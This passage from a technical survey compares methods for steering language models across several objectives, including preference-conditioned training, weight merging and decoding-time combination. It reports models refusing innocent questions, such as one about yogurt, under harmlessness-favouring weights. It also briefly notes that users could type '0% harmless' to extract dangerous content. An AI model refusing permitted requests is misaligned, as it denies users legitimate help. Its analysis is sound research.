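The loss is the negative log-probability of each response given its input, so the model learns what responses with particular scores look like. At inference, a separate mapping converts the user's preference vector into target scores. This mapping must reflect which scores are achievable. For example, an even split should become (0.7, 0.7), because (0.5, 0.5) would be lower than necessary and no response in the training data scored (1, 1). According to *Preference Orchestrator*, RiC adds an online stage after this initial training, in which the model answers under randomly drawn preferences, a filter keeps high-scoring answers, and the model trains on those.

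Directional Preference Alignment (2024) uses a similar sequence of supervised training and filtered sampling. Controllable Preference Optimization (2024) also puts a desired level for each objective in the prompt, but it trains on preference data, as DPO does.

Panacea (2024) puts the vector inside the network. A low-rank adapter adds a small correction to each large weight matrix, built from a few pairs of vectors. Panacea assigns one pair, *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ, to each objective and uses the preference vector to set their strength. These strengths are the correction's singular values. Leaving out a constant and the part that doesn't depend on the preference, the correction is

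$$\Delta W(w)=\sum_k w_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Changing the preference vector rescales these terms in every adapted layer. Conditional Language Policy (CLP, 2024) keeps several copies of some parameters and combines them in proportions that depend on the vector. This resembles merging separately trained experts, except that CLP trains the copies together, for the mixtures users will ask for.

Text is the easiest interface to build, but it is also easier for a model to ignore. Lee and colleagues report that the CLP researchers found a prompt-conditioned model particularly sensitive to the distribution of training vectors. Lee and colleagues also reimplemented MO-ODPO (2025), which puts the vector in the prompt and trains with DPO on pairs of the model's own answers. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the answers barely changed with the vector, even after four epochs of training. DPO learns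 only which answer in a pair wins. If the starting model's answers hardly differ on the objectives, changing the vector rarely changes the winner, so the model learns little about how to follow the vector. The original MO-ODPO study used full fine-tuning on a larger model and did get a range of trade-offs.

### Exchange rates and target proportions

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also writes the vector into the prompt, as a tag and a number for each objective, but it aims for results in the proportions the vector gives, rather than the highest weighted sum. In its toy example, a fisherman spends each step either fishing or gathering wood. Either activity succeeds half the time, so over 200 steps he collects about 100 items however he divides his time. With weights of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, 100 pieces of wood give a weighted sum of 60, while 60 pieces of wood and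 40 fish give only 52. The paper's method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), aims for the 60–40 split. It got close to such splits, whereas policies trained on weighted sums tended to collect mostly one good.

The weighted-sum policies did what the sum rewards, although the paper presents this as a failure to follow the vector. The vector is an exchange rate in weighted-sum training and a target proportion in MOC, so a user needs to know which of the two a model was built for.

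For language models, MOC combines both readings of the preference vector. It maximises the weighted reward and subtracts a penalty when the mean squared error between the average scores and the vector exceeds a tolerance. During training, MOC recomputes the two coefficients that balance these terms, using a two-term version of the MGDA calculation. Like PAMA, it uses advantages in place of full gradients, so it needs about as much computation as RLHF with one objective.

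Before comparing scores with the vector, MOC rescales them so that the running average becomes 1 and one standard deviation becomes 0.5. An entry of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a score one standard deviation below average, and the penalty alone would pull a better score down towards it. He and colleagues say that higher rewards are not always better when the goal is control. But a user who splits priority evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness probably wants the best available compromise, not a deliberately below-average safety score.

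The main experiment trained Llama-2-7B on eleven vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The researchers measured how closely the outcomes followed the vectors using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both come in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. MOC scored 1.00 both for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humour against helpfulness, as did separately trained models. RiC scored 0.91 and 0.78.

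MOC had a higher hypervolume than any baseline. On harmlessness and helpfulness, it scored 10.2, compared with 9.3 for RiC and 9.0 for the separate models. On humour and helpfulness, it scored 14.2, compared with 6.7 for RiC and 6.8 for the separate models. The separate models covered only five preference vectors, so fewer points counted towards their hypervolume. Reward models did all the scoring.

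### When the average hides a badly served vector

Kendall's tau measures only the order of the outcomes, so a model could get the order right and still do much worse than it should at some vectors. Lee and colleagues give a short argument that averaging over vectors can make this more likely. Suppose that 90% of the training vectors fall in an easy region and 10% in a hard one. One model earns a weighted reward of 0.8 in the easy region and 0.6 in the hard one, while another earns 1.0 and 0.4. Training on the average favours the second model (0.94 against 0.78), even though users in the hard region get a third less. More generally, if a change gains Δ in the easy region and loses Δ in a hard region that has probability ε, the average rises by (1 − 2ε)Δ, which is positive whenever ε is below one half.

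On BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, RiC had a higher average return than Panacea across eleven preference vectors (0.828 against 0.766). But on each method's worst vector, RiC's return was 0.024 and Panacea's was 0.315.

Drawing more training vectors from the hard region would help, but developers don't know in advance where that region is. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed distributions on HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant conversations. The distribution concentrated on even splits was the best of the three when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst when they were humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed.

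Their method, MAESTRO, lets the distribution change during training. It draws vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters α determine whether even splits, extremes or one side come up most often, and solves

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\theta)\big],$$

where J_w is the average weighted reward when the model receives w. Each round has two parts. An adversary first draws eight vectors, looks at how well the model's answers score under them, and shifts α towards the vectors with low returns. The model then trains on 64 prompts with vectors from the updated distribution. The adversary uses each score's smoothed rank within the batch, so that an objective with large raw scores does not dominate. Always training on the single worst vector would be simpler, but that vector can jump from one step to the next, so MAESTRO keeps the training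 spread over a neighbourhood.

The table gives harmlessness and helpfulness results on BeaverTails, with Llama-2-7B as the base model and returns averaged over five runs. Bone Soups is a variant of rewarded soups that merges experts trained on skewed mixtures of the objectives.

| Method | GPU hours | Average return | Return at the worst-served vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven separate models | 101.94 | not given | not given |
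| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 0.976 | 0.293 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 1.124 | 0.407 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 0.828 | 0.024 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 0.766 | 0.315 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 1.320 | 0.760 |

Training MAESTRO took about as long as one of the eleven separate runs, which took 9.3 hours each. In the plotted fronts it matched or beat the separate models, which is surprising for one network that has to handle every preference vector. The Panacea figures come from a reimplementation, because Lee and colleagues had no code they could run in their setting.

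The advantage disappeared in summarisation. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478 and Bone Soups' was 1.470, a difference well within the variation between runs. MAESTRO's return at its worst preference vector ranked fourth of five. The objectives, summary quality and faithfulness to the source, hardly conflict. Their reward models ordered pairs of responses the same way 44% of the time, near the 50% expected by chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every vector. Separately trained models also differed only slightly, so MAESTRO may still have been using the vector.

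A more basic weakness is that the adversary selects the lowest return, which may not be where the model has the most room to improve. In the three-response example, the best achievable weighted reward is 1 when only one objective counts but 0.7 under an even split. Even a perfect model would therefore score lowest near an even split, and the adversary would keep directing training there. Ranking the scores removes differences in scale but not this difference in what is achievable. Comparing each return with that of a separately trained model would remove it, but would require training all those models.

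### Letting the prompt choose the vector

Few users could say whether a question about a delicate political topic calls for 60% or 70% honesty. *Preference Orchestrator* proposes a small network, PRO, that predicts the vector from the prompt. Its training data are existing pairs of responses in which annotators preferred one. Reward models score the preferred response on every objective, and a softmax turns the scores into a target vector:

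$$w_k^{*}=\frac{\exp(r_k(x,y^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j(x,y^+)/\tau)},$$

where τ controls how sharply the vector favours the highest score. The idea is that if annotators preferred a response that is very accurate and not at all funny, accuracy probably mattered for that prompt.

This target depends on where each reward model's scores are centered, which is arbitrary. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't affect its comparisons between responses, but it does change the softmax. With τ at 1, a response that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness has a target of (0.73, 0.27). If the harmlessness model scored everything two points higher, the same response would have a target of (0.27, 0.73).

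A developer can use PRO in ordinary weighted-sum reinforcement learning, where each prompt gets its own preference vector without the user stating one. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, a Qwen-2.5-7B model trained this way won 63.5% of its comparisons, while one trained with fixed equal weights won 44.2%. The gap is large partly because the fixed-weight model did worse than both supervised fine-tuning alone (48.5%) and reinforcement learning with a single reward model (55.3%). The paper also offers a theorem that adaptive vectors are superior, but the theorem as printed gives only lower bounds on how far each approach falls short of the optimum, which cannot show that PRO's shortfall is small.

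PRO can also supply the preference vectors for training a conditioned model, replacing the ones RiC draws at random. In a test on assistant conversations, with harmlessness and helpfulness weighted equally, this raised the harmlessness score from 0.34 to 0.57 and the helpfulness score from 2.00 to 2.10.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, casts doubt on the softmax targets. Its method, MEAL, alternates between training the language model and training the network that predicts the vectors. The language model first answers under predicted vectors and learns from the top 70% of its answers. MEAL then adjusts the predicting network so that its vectors make those answers more likely, with the softmax target as a weaker guide. When the researchers replaced the predicted vectors with ones taken directly from reward scores, the model did worse than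 with random vectors. PRO, by contrast, outperformed random draws. The two experiments use different base models and give the model the vector in different ways, so it is unclear which result is more general.

Xu and colleagues plot better fronts for MEAL than for RiC and rewarded soups in most comparisons, but they give no numerical tables. MEAL conditions the model in an unusually restrictive way. It converts the preference vector into a fixed set of numbers and adds them to the network's last hidden state, just before the final linear layer computes a score for each token. By the paper's formula, a given preference vector adds the same amount to a token's score in every context. It might make words of apology more likely, for instance, but it can't by itself do so only after dangerous questions. Any such distinction has to come from the rest of the model or from using a different vector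 for each prompt.

Predicting the vector means users don't have to choose one, which most of them cannot do well, and it lets a medical question and a request for a limerick get different trade-offs. It may also be safer, because when the vector is text in the prompt, a user who wants dangerous instructions can try typing "0% harmless" unless the operator blocks it. But two people who ask the same question get the same trade-off, even if one wants a blunt answer and the other a cautious one, and the predicted vector reflects the annotators' tastes and the reward models' scales. MEAL and the conditioned version of PRO still accept a vector from the user. The reinforcement learning version of PRO does not, so an operator who disagrees with its trade-offs has to retrain it.

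### New vectors and new objectives

The model can handle a preference vector between those used in training without being retrained. He and colleagues tested MOC on four groups of randomly drawn vectors for each of two pairs of objectives. MOC's outcomes came in the right order in all eight tests, compared with three of eight for RiC, and MOC had the higher hypervolume every time. The test was easy because the training vectors were 0.1 apart, so every new vector was within 0.05 of one used in training. With five or six objectives, the gaps would be much larger for the same number of training vectors.

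None of these studies directly tested a preference vector outside the training range. He and colleagues argue that no valid vector falls outside that range for MOC, because its training includes the vectors that put all the weight on one objective, and every other valid vector is a mixture of those. This is correct, but it does not apply to a model trained only on moderate trade-offs. The closest evidence comes from a model in the MAESTRO study trained on a distribution concentrated on even splits, where fewer than one draw in 500 gave either objective less than 10%. The model still covered a wide front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but not for humour and helpfulness. A developer who expects users to ask for extremes should therefore include them in training, and should expect to retrain a model that was not trained on them.

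Adding a new objective generally requires retraining. MOC hasn't been trained on a tag for it, Panacea has no pair of vectors for it, and MEAL's input has no place for another number. Describing the objectives in plain language is more flexible. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the prompt, asking for humour and helpfulness. They also ran the reverse experiment. The trained models' answers spanned a range four to five times as wide as the base model's under the same prompts, and traced most of a front.

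That is encouraging, but both pairs include helpfulness, so only half of each task was new. The humour classifier also gives higher scores to brief, casual replies, while the helpfulness instruction is to write detailed ones. A model that had learned to write less when helpfulness counts for less could score fairly well on humour without being funnier. An objective unrelated to the trained ones, such as citing sources, would be a better test.

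Even for familiar objectives, how well a model appears to follow the preference vector depends on which reward model scores its answers. When Lee and colleagues rescored existing answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead and RiC's front fell well inside those of the other methods. On HH-RLHF, the new reward models also revealed that, under vectors favouring harmlessness, all the methods produced models that refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model had rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalised them. Changing the preference vector can't correct a fault like this, which requires replacing the reward model and training again.

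## Merging models trained for separate objectives

A conditioned model has to learn every trade-off during training, and adding an objective usually means training it again. Merging needs less planning. A developer trains one expert model per objective, then averages the experts' weights in proportions that anyone can change later without further training. However, each expert learns separately from its own reward model, so the average may turn out to be a poor model, which developers can discover only after training the experts.

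### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed the basic method, which has four steps:

1. Start from one pretrained model that already follows instructions, and make a copy for each objective.
2. Train each copy by reinforcement learning on the reward model for its own objective. This produces the experts θ₁, …, θ_K, where θₖ stands for all the numbers in expert *k*'s network.
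3. Choose merging coefficients a₁, …, a_K, which are nonnegative and sum to one, and average the experts number by number: θ = Σ aₖθₖ.
4. Run the result as a single ordinary network.

The simplest option is to use the preference vector as the coefficients. The developer can also try several sets of coefficients on validation examples and keep the merge that scores best, which requires generating some extra text but no more training. Two training runs therefore give a continuous range of models between two objectives, whereas reinforcement learning on a weighted sum needs a separate run for each weighting.

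A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so there is no general reason why an average of two good networks should be any good. Rame and colleagues state what they rely on as two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity. Writing Rₖ(θ) for the average reward of model θ on objective *k*, it requires for every objective that

$$R_k\Big(\sum_j a_j\theta_j\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_j a_j R_k(\theta_j).$$

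If the helpfulness expert scores 1.0 on helpfulness and the harmlessness expert scores 0.2, an even merge must score at least 0.6. This requirement is fairly modest, since a merge can meet it and still do much worse than a model trained on the mixed reward. The second, stronger hypothesis is that merges between the experts cover the whole Pareto front of models that the same training procedure could reach. If so, every preference vector has a merge that is optimal for it.

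The original language experiments used LLaMA-7b, a model with seven billion parameters. The researchers trained pairs of experts to summarise news and Reddit posts, answer technical questions, write film reviews and act as an assistant. The merges scored above the straight line between the two experts' scores, as the first hypothesis requires. Their front also passed through the point reached by a model trained on an equal mix of both rewards.

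For the two summarisation tasks, the researchers also trained models on a range of weighted sums and compared the complete fronts. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Merging did slightly worse than weighted-sum training on news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). It required two training runs instead of many.

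For image generation, the researchers trained two experts on reward models for different aesthetic tastes, then merged them. Surprisingly, when the second expert had a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2, the merged model scored higher on the first objective than the first expert did. Averaging can apparently cancel some of the errors that individual training runs introduce.

The evidence from language tasks is weaker than their range suggests. In summarisation, one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy, which can conflict. In the other tasks, however, the reward models all scored answers for adequacy, though they differed in architecture and training procedure. Models trained on such similar rewards should be easy to average. None of the language tasks tested a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

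In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested merging on preferences that contradict each other. They defined three pairs: answers for a schoolchild or for a doctoral student, concise or exhaustive answers, and friendly or unfriendly ones. They trained six experts from Tulu-7B, one for each preference, and averaged three at a time to serve all eight combinations. The main comparison was with a single model trained on all eight, with the desired preferences written in its prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models won 55.2% of their comparisons with the other methods on average, and the prompted model won 52.5%. In the paper's second set of comparisons, the prompted model led by 58.7% to 55.3%.

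That is roughly a draw, and the comparison used only 50 test prompts. The practical advantage of merging is that the training work grows more slowly than the number of preference combinations. Ten such pairs would give 1,024 combinations but require only 20 experts, and adding a preference would mean training one more expert and leaving the others unchanged.

### When the average loses what both experts know

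Averaging two experts' parameters can remove a preference they share. Suppose a network scores one response as the square of a hidden parameter and the only alternative as 0. One expert ends training with the parameter at +2 and the other at −2, so both give the first response a score of 4 and choose it about 98% of the time. The average of the two parameters is 0, so the merged model gives both responses a score of 0 and chooses each half the time.

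Merging does more damage the farther apart the experts are. With squaring, the merged score falls short of the average of the experts' scores by ((p − q)/2)², where *p* and *q* are the two hidden parameters. The shortfall is 4 for +2 and −2, but only about 0.02 for 2.1 and 1.8. This is why merging depends on a shared starting point. Experts that begin as the same network and move only a little remain close enough for averaging to be nearly harmless. Rame and colleagues make a similar argument for real networks, showing that averaging weights approximates averaging predictions while the experts' weights stay close together.

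Shi and colleagues deliberately produced the sign problem in a real network. An attention layer, which determines how much each token draws on the others, multiplies a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so the network behaves the same. The researchers trained two T5-large models, one for relevance and one for factual accuracy, and found that merging them worked about as well as combining their predictions. After they reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model, merging did noticeably worse than combining predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to reverse signs like this, so the test is stronger evidence that experts should be kept close than that normal soups are flawed.

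The experts must therefore have the same architecture and initialisation. Models of different sizes have no matching weights to average. Two models with the same architecture but separate pretraining have matching positions, but the neuron in a given position may have an entirely different function in each. According to Rame and colleagues, linear mode connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch, and attempts to repair it by reordering the neurons have had only moderate success. Combining the experts' predictions instead of their weights requires only a shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

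The problem of products recurs on a smaller scale with low-rank adapters. An adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as a product *BA* of two thin matrices. Averaging the products of two experts gives half of each change, whereas averaging the *B* matrices and the *A* matrices separately gives a quarter of each change, plus two cross terms that neither expert learned.

Merging is exact in one special case. Suppose that the experts differ only in a final linear layer, which turns the network's last hidden state *h* into a score (a logit) for each possible next token. Expert *k* computes Wₖh, and the merged model computes

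$$\Big(\sum_k a_k W_k\Big)h=\sum_k a_k\,(W_k h).$$

If the experts differ only in their output layer, merging their weights gives the same result as adding their logits. Under the KL penalty, the preference vector also gives the right coefficients for this sum, at least for complete responses. Each ideal expert's probability is proportional to the reference probability times exp(rₖ/β), so a weighted sum of the experts' log-probabilities gives the weighted sum of rewards that the optimum requires. This argument doesn't apply when the experts differ in earlier layers.

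### A proof that the best model can be off the line

Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, the best model for a preference vector need not be a merge of the experts. Their counterexample has three objectives and three responses. Response *k* scores 1 on objective *k* and 0 on the other two, the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and the KL coefficient β is 1. The network has two layers, and each merging coefficient aₖ enters once in each layer, so the merged model gives response *k* a logit of aₖ².

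For the preference vector (0, 1/3, 2/3), the optimal logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or these numbers plus any constant. Producing logits of exactly 0, 1/3 and 2/3 would require merging coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which sum to 1.39 instead of the required 1. Adding a positive constant to the logits makes the sum even larger, so no merge reaches the optimum.

Merging loses little in this example. If the preference vector supplies the merging coefficients, the merged model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.42, compared with 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45 at the optimum. On the regularised objective, it achieves about 87% of the optimum's improvement over the reference model. The theorem shows that the second hypothesis of rewarded soups can fail, but not how often it fails in large networks or how much is lost when it does. The loss can also be total, as in the +2 and −2 example.

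Shi and colleagues add that even where the best model is a merge, the right coefficients may differ from the preference vector. An example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, helps to separate the two problems. A model has just two weights, *x* and *y*, and the rewards are

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The expert for the first objective is at (1, 1) and the expert for the second is at (3, −1). With equal preference weights, plain merging gives (2, 0), but the best model is at (2, −0.6).

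The second reward penalises errors in *y* four times as heavily as the first, so the best value of *y* is four fifths of the way from the first expert to the second, which requires coefficients of (0.2, 0.8). The two rewards penalise errors in *x* equally, so the best coefficients for *x* are (0.5, 0.5). No single pair of coefficients suits both weights, so the optimum lies off the line between the two experts.

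| Model | Position (x, y) | Reward with equal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expert for objective 1 | (1, 1) | −10 |
| Expert for objective 2 | (3, −1) | −4 |
| Merge with coefficients (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) | −3.5 |
| Best possible merge of the two experts, with coefficients (0.29, 0.71) | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Merge of two experts trained on mixed rewards | (2, −0.58) | −2.601 |
| True optimum | (2, −0.6) | −2.6 |

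Plain merging falls 0.9 short of the optimum here, and better coefficients alone would recover about 0.64 of that. A developer who uses the preference vector as the merging coefficients without testing others may therefore get a worse result than merging can achieve.

### Bone Soup: experts trained on mixed rewards

The second-last row of the table uses the method that Xie and colleagues propose, Bone Soup. It trains each expert on a mixture in which one objective dominates:

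$$h_k=\rho\,r_k+\frac{1-\rho}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}r_j.$$

The number ρ is the dominant objective's share, which the researchers keep between 0.5 and 1. At 1, the method would train the same experts as rewarded soups. In the example, ρ is 0.6, so one expert's training weights the first reward at 60% and the second at 40%, and the other expert's training reverses these weights. Both experts and their average end up near the middle of the range.

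Because each expert is now trained on a mix of rewards, the preference vector can't serve as the merging coefficients. Bone Soup instead solves for the coefficients that make the mixed rewards add up to the user's weighted reward, by inverting a small matrix. With ρ at 0.6, a preference vector of (0.55, 0.45) gives merging coefficients of (0.75, 0.25).

A preference vector outside the range of the mixtures needs a negative coefficient, so the merge has to extrapolate beyond the experts. For a user who cares only about the first objective, the coefficients are (3, −2). In the example, this puts the merged model at (1, 0.06), although the best model for that user is at (1, 1), where the plain expert was. A low ρ therefore improves the middle of the front but can make its ends worse. Xie and colleagues add that if ρ is too low, the experts become so similar that changing the coefficients has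 little effect. They choose ρ by comparing several values in short training runs.

The best independent evidence for Bone Soup is Lee and colleagues' comparison on BeaverTails, where it beat rewarded soups with almost the same training time, so the correction seems worthwhile. Both soups still did worse than MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues attribute this to soups producing intermediate trade-offs with a rule applied after training instead of optimising for them.

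### Merging models or mixing their data

A developer who needs only one balanced model can pool the training data for all the objectives and train once, which is simpler than merging. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They tested twelve merging methods and three ways of mixing data, using ten preference datasets and two model families, and concluded that merging is generally better.

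Most of the merging methods they tested average the experts' changes from the starting model instead of the complete models. These methods subtract the starting model's weights from each expert's, edit the differences, and add the average back to the starting model. Some delete part of each difference so that the experts conflict less. Others use singular value decomposition (SVD) to split each layer's difference into separate directions, ranked by how much the layer changed along them, and keep only the strongest.

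Yang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the SVD methods. First, noise in the preference data leaves unusual weight changes in every expert, and these accumulate as the merge includes more experts. They saw this effect grow from three experts to twelve. Second, the methods keep the same number of directions in every layer, even though the changes from training spread across many more directions in some layers than in others.

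The paper's method, RESM, addresses both. Within each row of a weight matrix, it identifies the changes more than three standard deviations above the average size and uses their total size to set each expert's influence on that layer. It then keeps between 20% and 80% of the directions, depending on what share of the layer's weights barely changed. The paper reports gains of 2% to 5% over data mixing and 1% to 3% over earlier merging methods.

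These differences are small, and RESM addresses a narrower problem than rewarded soups. It computes each expert's influence from the weight changes themselves, and its formula doesn't include a preference vector. It is designed to find one good balance and offers no direct way to shift it towards more helpfulness or more harmlessness, although that control was the original attraction of merging.

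### Keeping updates in separate subspaces

Averaging two experts evenly also halves each expert's change, and where the changes point in opposite directions, they cancel. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by training for one objective at a time and restricting each new update to directions that the earlier objectives hardly use.

If a model is trained for safety first, that training changes each weight matrix by ΔW. An SVD of ΔW separates the directions that matter most for safe behaviour from those that matter little. When the model is then trained for helpfulness, a projection restricts the update to the directions that matter little for safety.

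It is hard to decide how many directions are free, because a direction that has almost no effect now may matter once helpfulness training strengthens it. OrthAlign tests for this in advance by raising the weakest directions to the average strength of the main ones and measuring how much the safety reward changes. It then frees as many directions as it can while keeping that change within a set tolerance.

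In theory, an update orthogonal to every direction in which safety is sensitive does not change the safety score to first order. Any remaining change depends on the curvature in the freed directions and the square of the update's size. This holds only for small updates, and it assumes that the gradient of the safety score lies entirely within the protected directions. The printed theorem also has a sign problem, because it defines safety as a score where higher is better but then limits how far that score can rise. The bound would be useful if the score were a loss, which is presumably what the researchers intended.

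Lin and colleagues report average improvements of 20.23% over the best-performing alternatives with two objectives and 13.96% with three. These figures are not comparable with RESM's much smaller gains because the two papers use different baselines and tests. OrthAlign also works differently. It produces one model through a fixed sequence of training stages, and a developer who wants a different balance between objectives has to repeat at least some of them.

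Some of the same researchers have since argued that the prompts are the main limit. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model on safety data and another on helpfulness data. The safety model gave harmless answers 90.4% of the time but won only 35.9% of its helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness model won 68.3% of its comparisons but gave harmless answers only 30.0% of the time. An even merge that just met the first hypothesis of rewarded soups would score about 52% on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness, a harmlessness score few operators would accept as safe.

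More than 30% of the responses sampled for pure safety prompts received the lowest helpfulness score, and drawing 64 samples per prompt instead of 16 did not improve the distribution of scores. The researchers therefore rewrote prompts to combine a safety problem with a legitimate request, so that a good answer had to be both safe and useful. When they trained for both objectives together, using these prompts raised the average reward by 4.6%. They did not test whether experts trained on such prompts also merge better, but this seems plausible because both experts would have been trained on questions that involve both objectives.

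## Combining predictions while the text is being written

A developer can run the experts side by side on the same text and combine their predictions for each next token, instead of averaging their weights. Under the KL penalty, this combination has an exact formula, at least for complete responses. Later methods replace the experts with smaller networks that score possible next tokens and steer one frozen model.

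### Multiplying the experts' probabilities

Shi and colleagues call their method multi-objective decoding (MOD). It starts from the closed-form optimum for a single objective. If training for objective *k* worked perfectly, expert *k* gives each response the probability

$$p_k(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_k(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_k(x)}.$$

Now raise each expert's probability to the power of its entry in the preference vector and multiply the results:

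$$\prod_k p_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\sum_k w_k}\,\exp\!\big(\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\prod_k Z_k(x)^{w_k}}.$$

The entries of the preference vector sum to one, so the reference probability appears once. The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The result is the optimum for the weighted reward. The calculation needs no reward model because the experts' probabilities already contain the scores.

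For the three responses used throughout, with β at 0.1 and an even preference vector, the numbers are as follows.

| Response | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | Plain average | Geometric mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (helpful, harmful) | 0.976 | 0.00004 | 0.488 | 0.176 |
| B (harmless, unhelpful) | 0.00004 | 0.976 | 0.488 | 0.176 |
| C (careful, partial) | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.649 |

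The geometric mean reproduces the optimum from the first section. Multiplying the experts' probabilities favours C because C is not very unlikely under either expert, whereas each of the other responses is almost impossible under one of them. The plain average behaves like choosing one of the two experts by coin toss, so it almost never produces C. Its average score is about 0.505 on both objectives, which is worse than the unaligned reference model's 0.54.

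The method therefore depends on small probabilities. Neither expert is likely to write C, but both give it a 2.4% probability, and that is the only sign that C would be a good compromise. Without a KL penalty, the helpfulness expert would always write A and the harmlessness expert would always write B, and nothing in their predictions would distinguish C from a response that is bad in every way. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that no rule for combining or merging the experts can be reliable if the penalty's gradient stays finite as a response's probability falls to zero, because an expert can then drop the response entirely. Total variation and chi-squared penalties have this problem. Other suitable penalties lead to different combining rules, such as a weighted harmonic mean for the forward KL divergence.

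### From whole responses to single tokens

A program cannot multiply the experts' probabilities for every possible response, so MOD applies the rule one token at a time. Each expert reads the prompt and the text so far, and the program picks the token *a* with the highest value of

$$\sum_k w_k\,\log p_k(a\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where *y*₍<t₎ is the text already written. This is the same as adding the experts' logits in the proportions of the preference vector. Changing the trade-off means changing those proportions, and the next token already reflects the change.

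Combining predictions token by token, rather than over whole responses, loses information. The exact probability of a next token under the combined distribution is proportional to the product above times a second factor, which MOD omits. This factor measures how closely the experts' predictions match across all possible continuations.

Suppose A begins "You can", B begins "You shouldn't", and C begins "Some". Both experts give "You" a probability of about 0.976, one because it favors A and the other because it favors B, and give "Some" 0.024. Multiplying their predictions token by token therefore also gives "You" 0.976, after which "can" and "shouldn't" are equally likely. Sampling this way would give C a probability of 0.024, the same as the plain average, instead of 0.649. The factor it leaves out is 1 for "Some" but only about 0.013 for "You", because the experts' predictions barely overlap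 after "You".

The example shows that an exact result about responses doesn't carry over to token choices, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation. Real text does offer many chances to recover, though, because later sentences can qualify a bad opening.

MOD also picks the top token instead of sampling. Shi and colleagues justify this with a theorem about the response with the highest combined score. Among all responses whose weighted reward reaches some level, this one is the most likely under the reference model. In the example, that response is C and the level is 0.7. The theorem again applies to whole responses, and although it guarantees that such a level exists, the user doesn't choose it. The algorithm can search more widely by keeping several partial texts, but the experiments kept only one. Because this procedure always gives the same answer to a prompt, the researchers could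 not measure its KL divergence from the reference model. They instead offered sample answers as evidence that it had not drifted far.

### How errors in the experts carry over

Real experts are never exactly optimal. Let *L* be the largest error in any expert's log-probability for any response, and *C* an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference model to each expert, whether real or optimal. Shi and colleagues prove that the combined distribution's divergence from the optimum is at most 2e^C·*L*. The shortfall on the regularised objective is β times this divergence.

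The exponential makes this a weak guarantee. In the three-response example, *C* is about 3.7. If every expert's probabilities are accurate to within about 10%, the theorem's bound on the shortfall is above 0.8, but the optimum improves on the reference model by only 0.042. A shorter argument gives a much better bound from the same assumption. Multiplying the experts' probabilities, raised to powers that sum to one, averages their log errors, so the log of the product is off by at most *L*. Rescaling adds at most another *L*. The divergence is therefore at most 2*L*, whatever *C* is, and the shortfall in the example is at most 0.02.

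Even the better bound is hard to use. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token can grow to 1 over a hundred tokens. *L* also covers responses that were rare in the experts' training data, including the compromises that the method needs to find. The bound does not account for the loss from working token by token.

### What MOD achieved

The main experiments used Llama-2 models with seven billion parameters, which are from an earlier generation. Shi and colleagues trained one expert per objective with PPO, then compared MOD with rewarded soups and with separate reinforcement learning runs for each preference vector. In summarisation, MOD's Pareto front was generally above those of both alternatives. On assistant conversations, MOD beat rewarded soups for every pair of objectives but fell behind the separate runs when harmlessness was traded against humour. On BeaverTails,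 with experts trained by DPO, MOD was slightly behind MODPO.

MOD's best-known result is a 12.8% higher overall reward than merging when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour are weighted equally (0.44 against 0.39). The percentage means little because the zero point of these scores is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would shrink the gain to 3.6%. On the individual objectives, MOD scored higher on harmlessness (0.50 against 0.22) and humour (0.67 against 0.46), but much lower on helpfulness (0.15 against 0.49). Merging had the higher overall reward on three of the ten weightings tested, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4.

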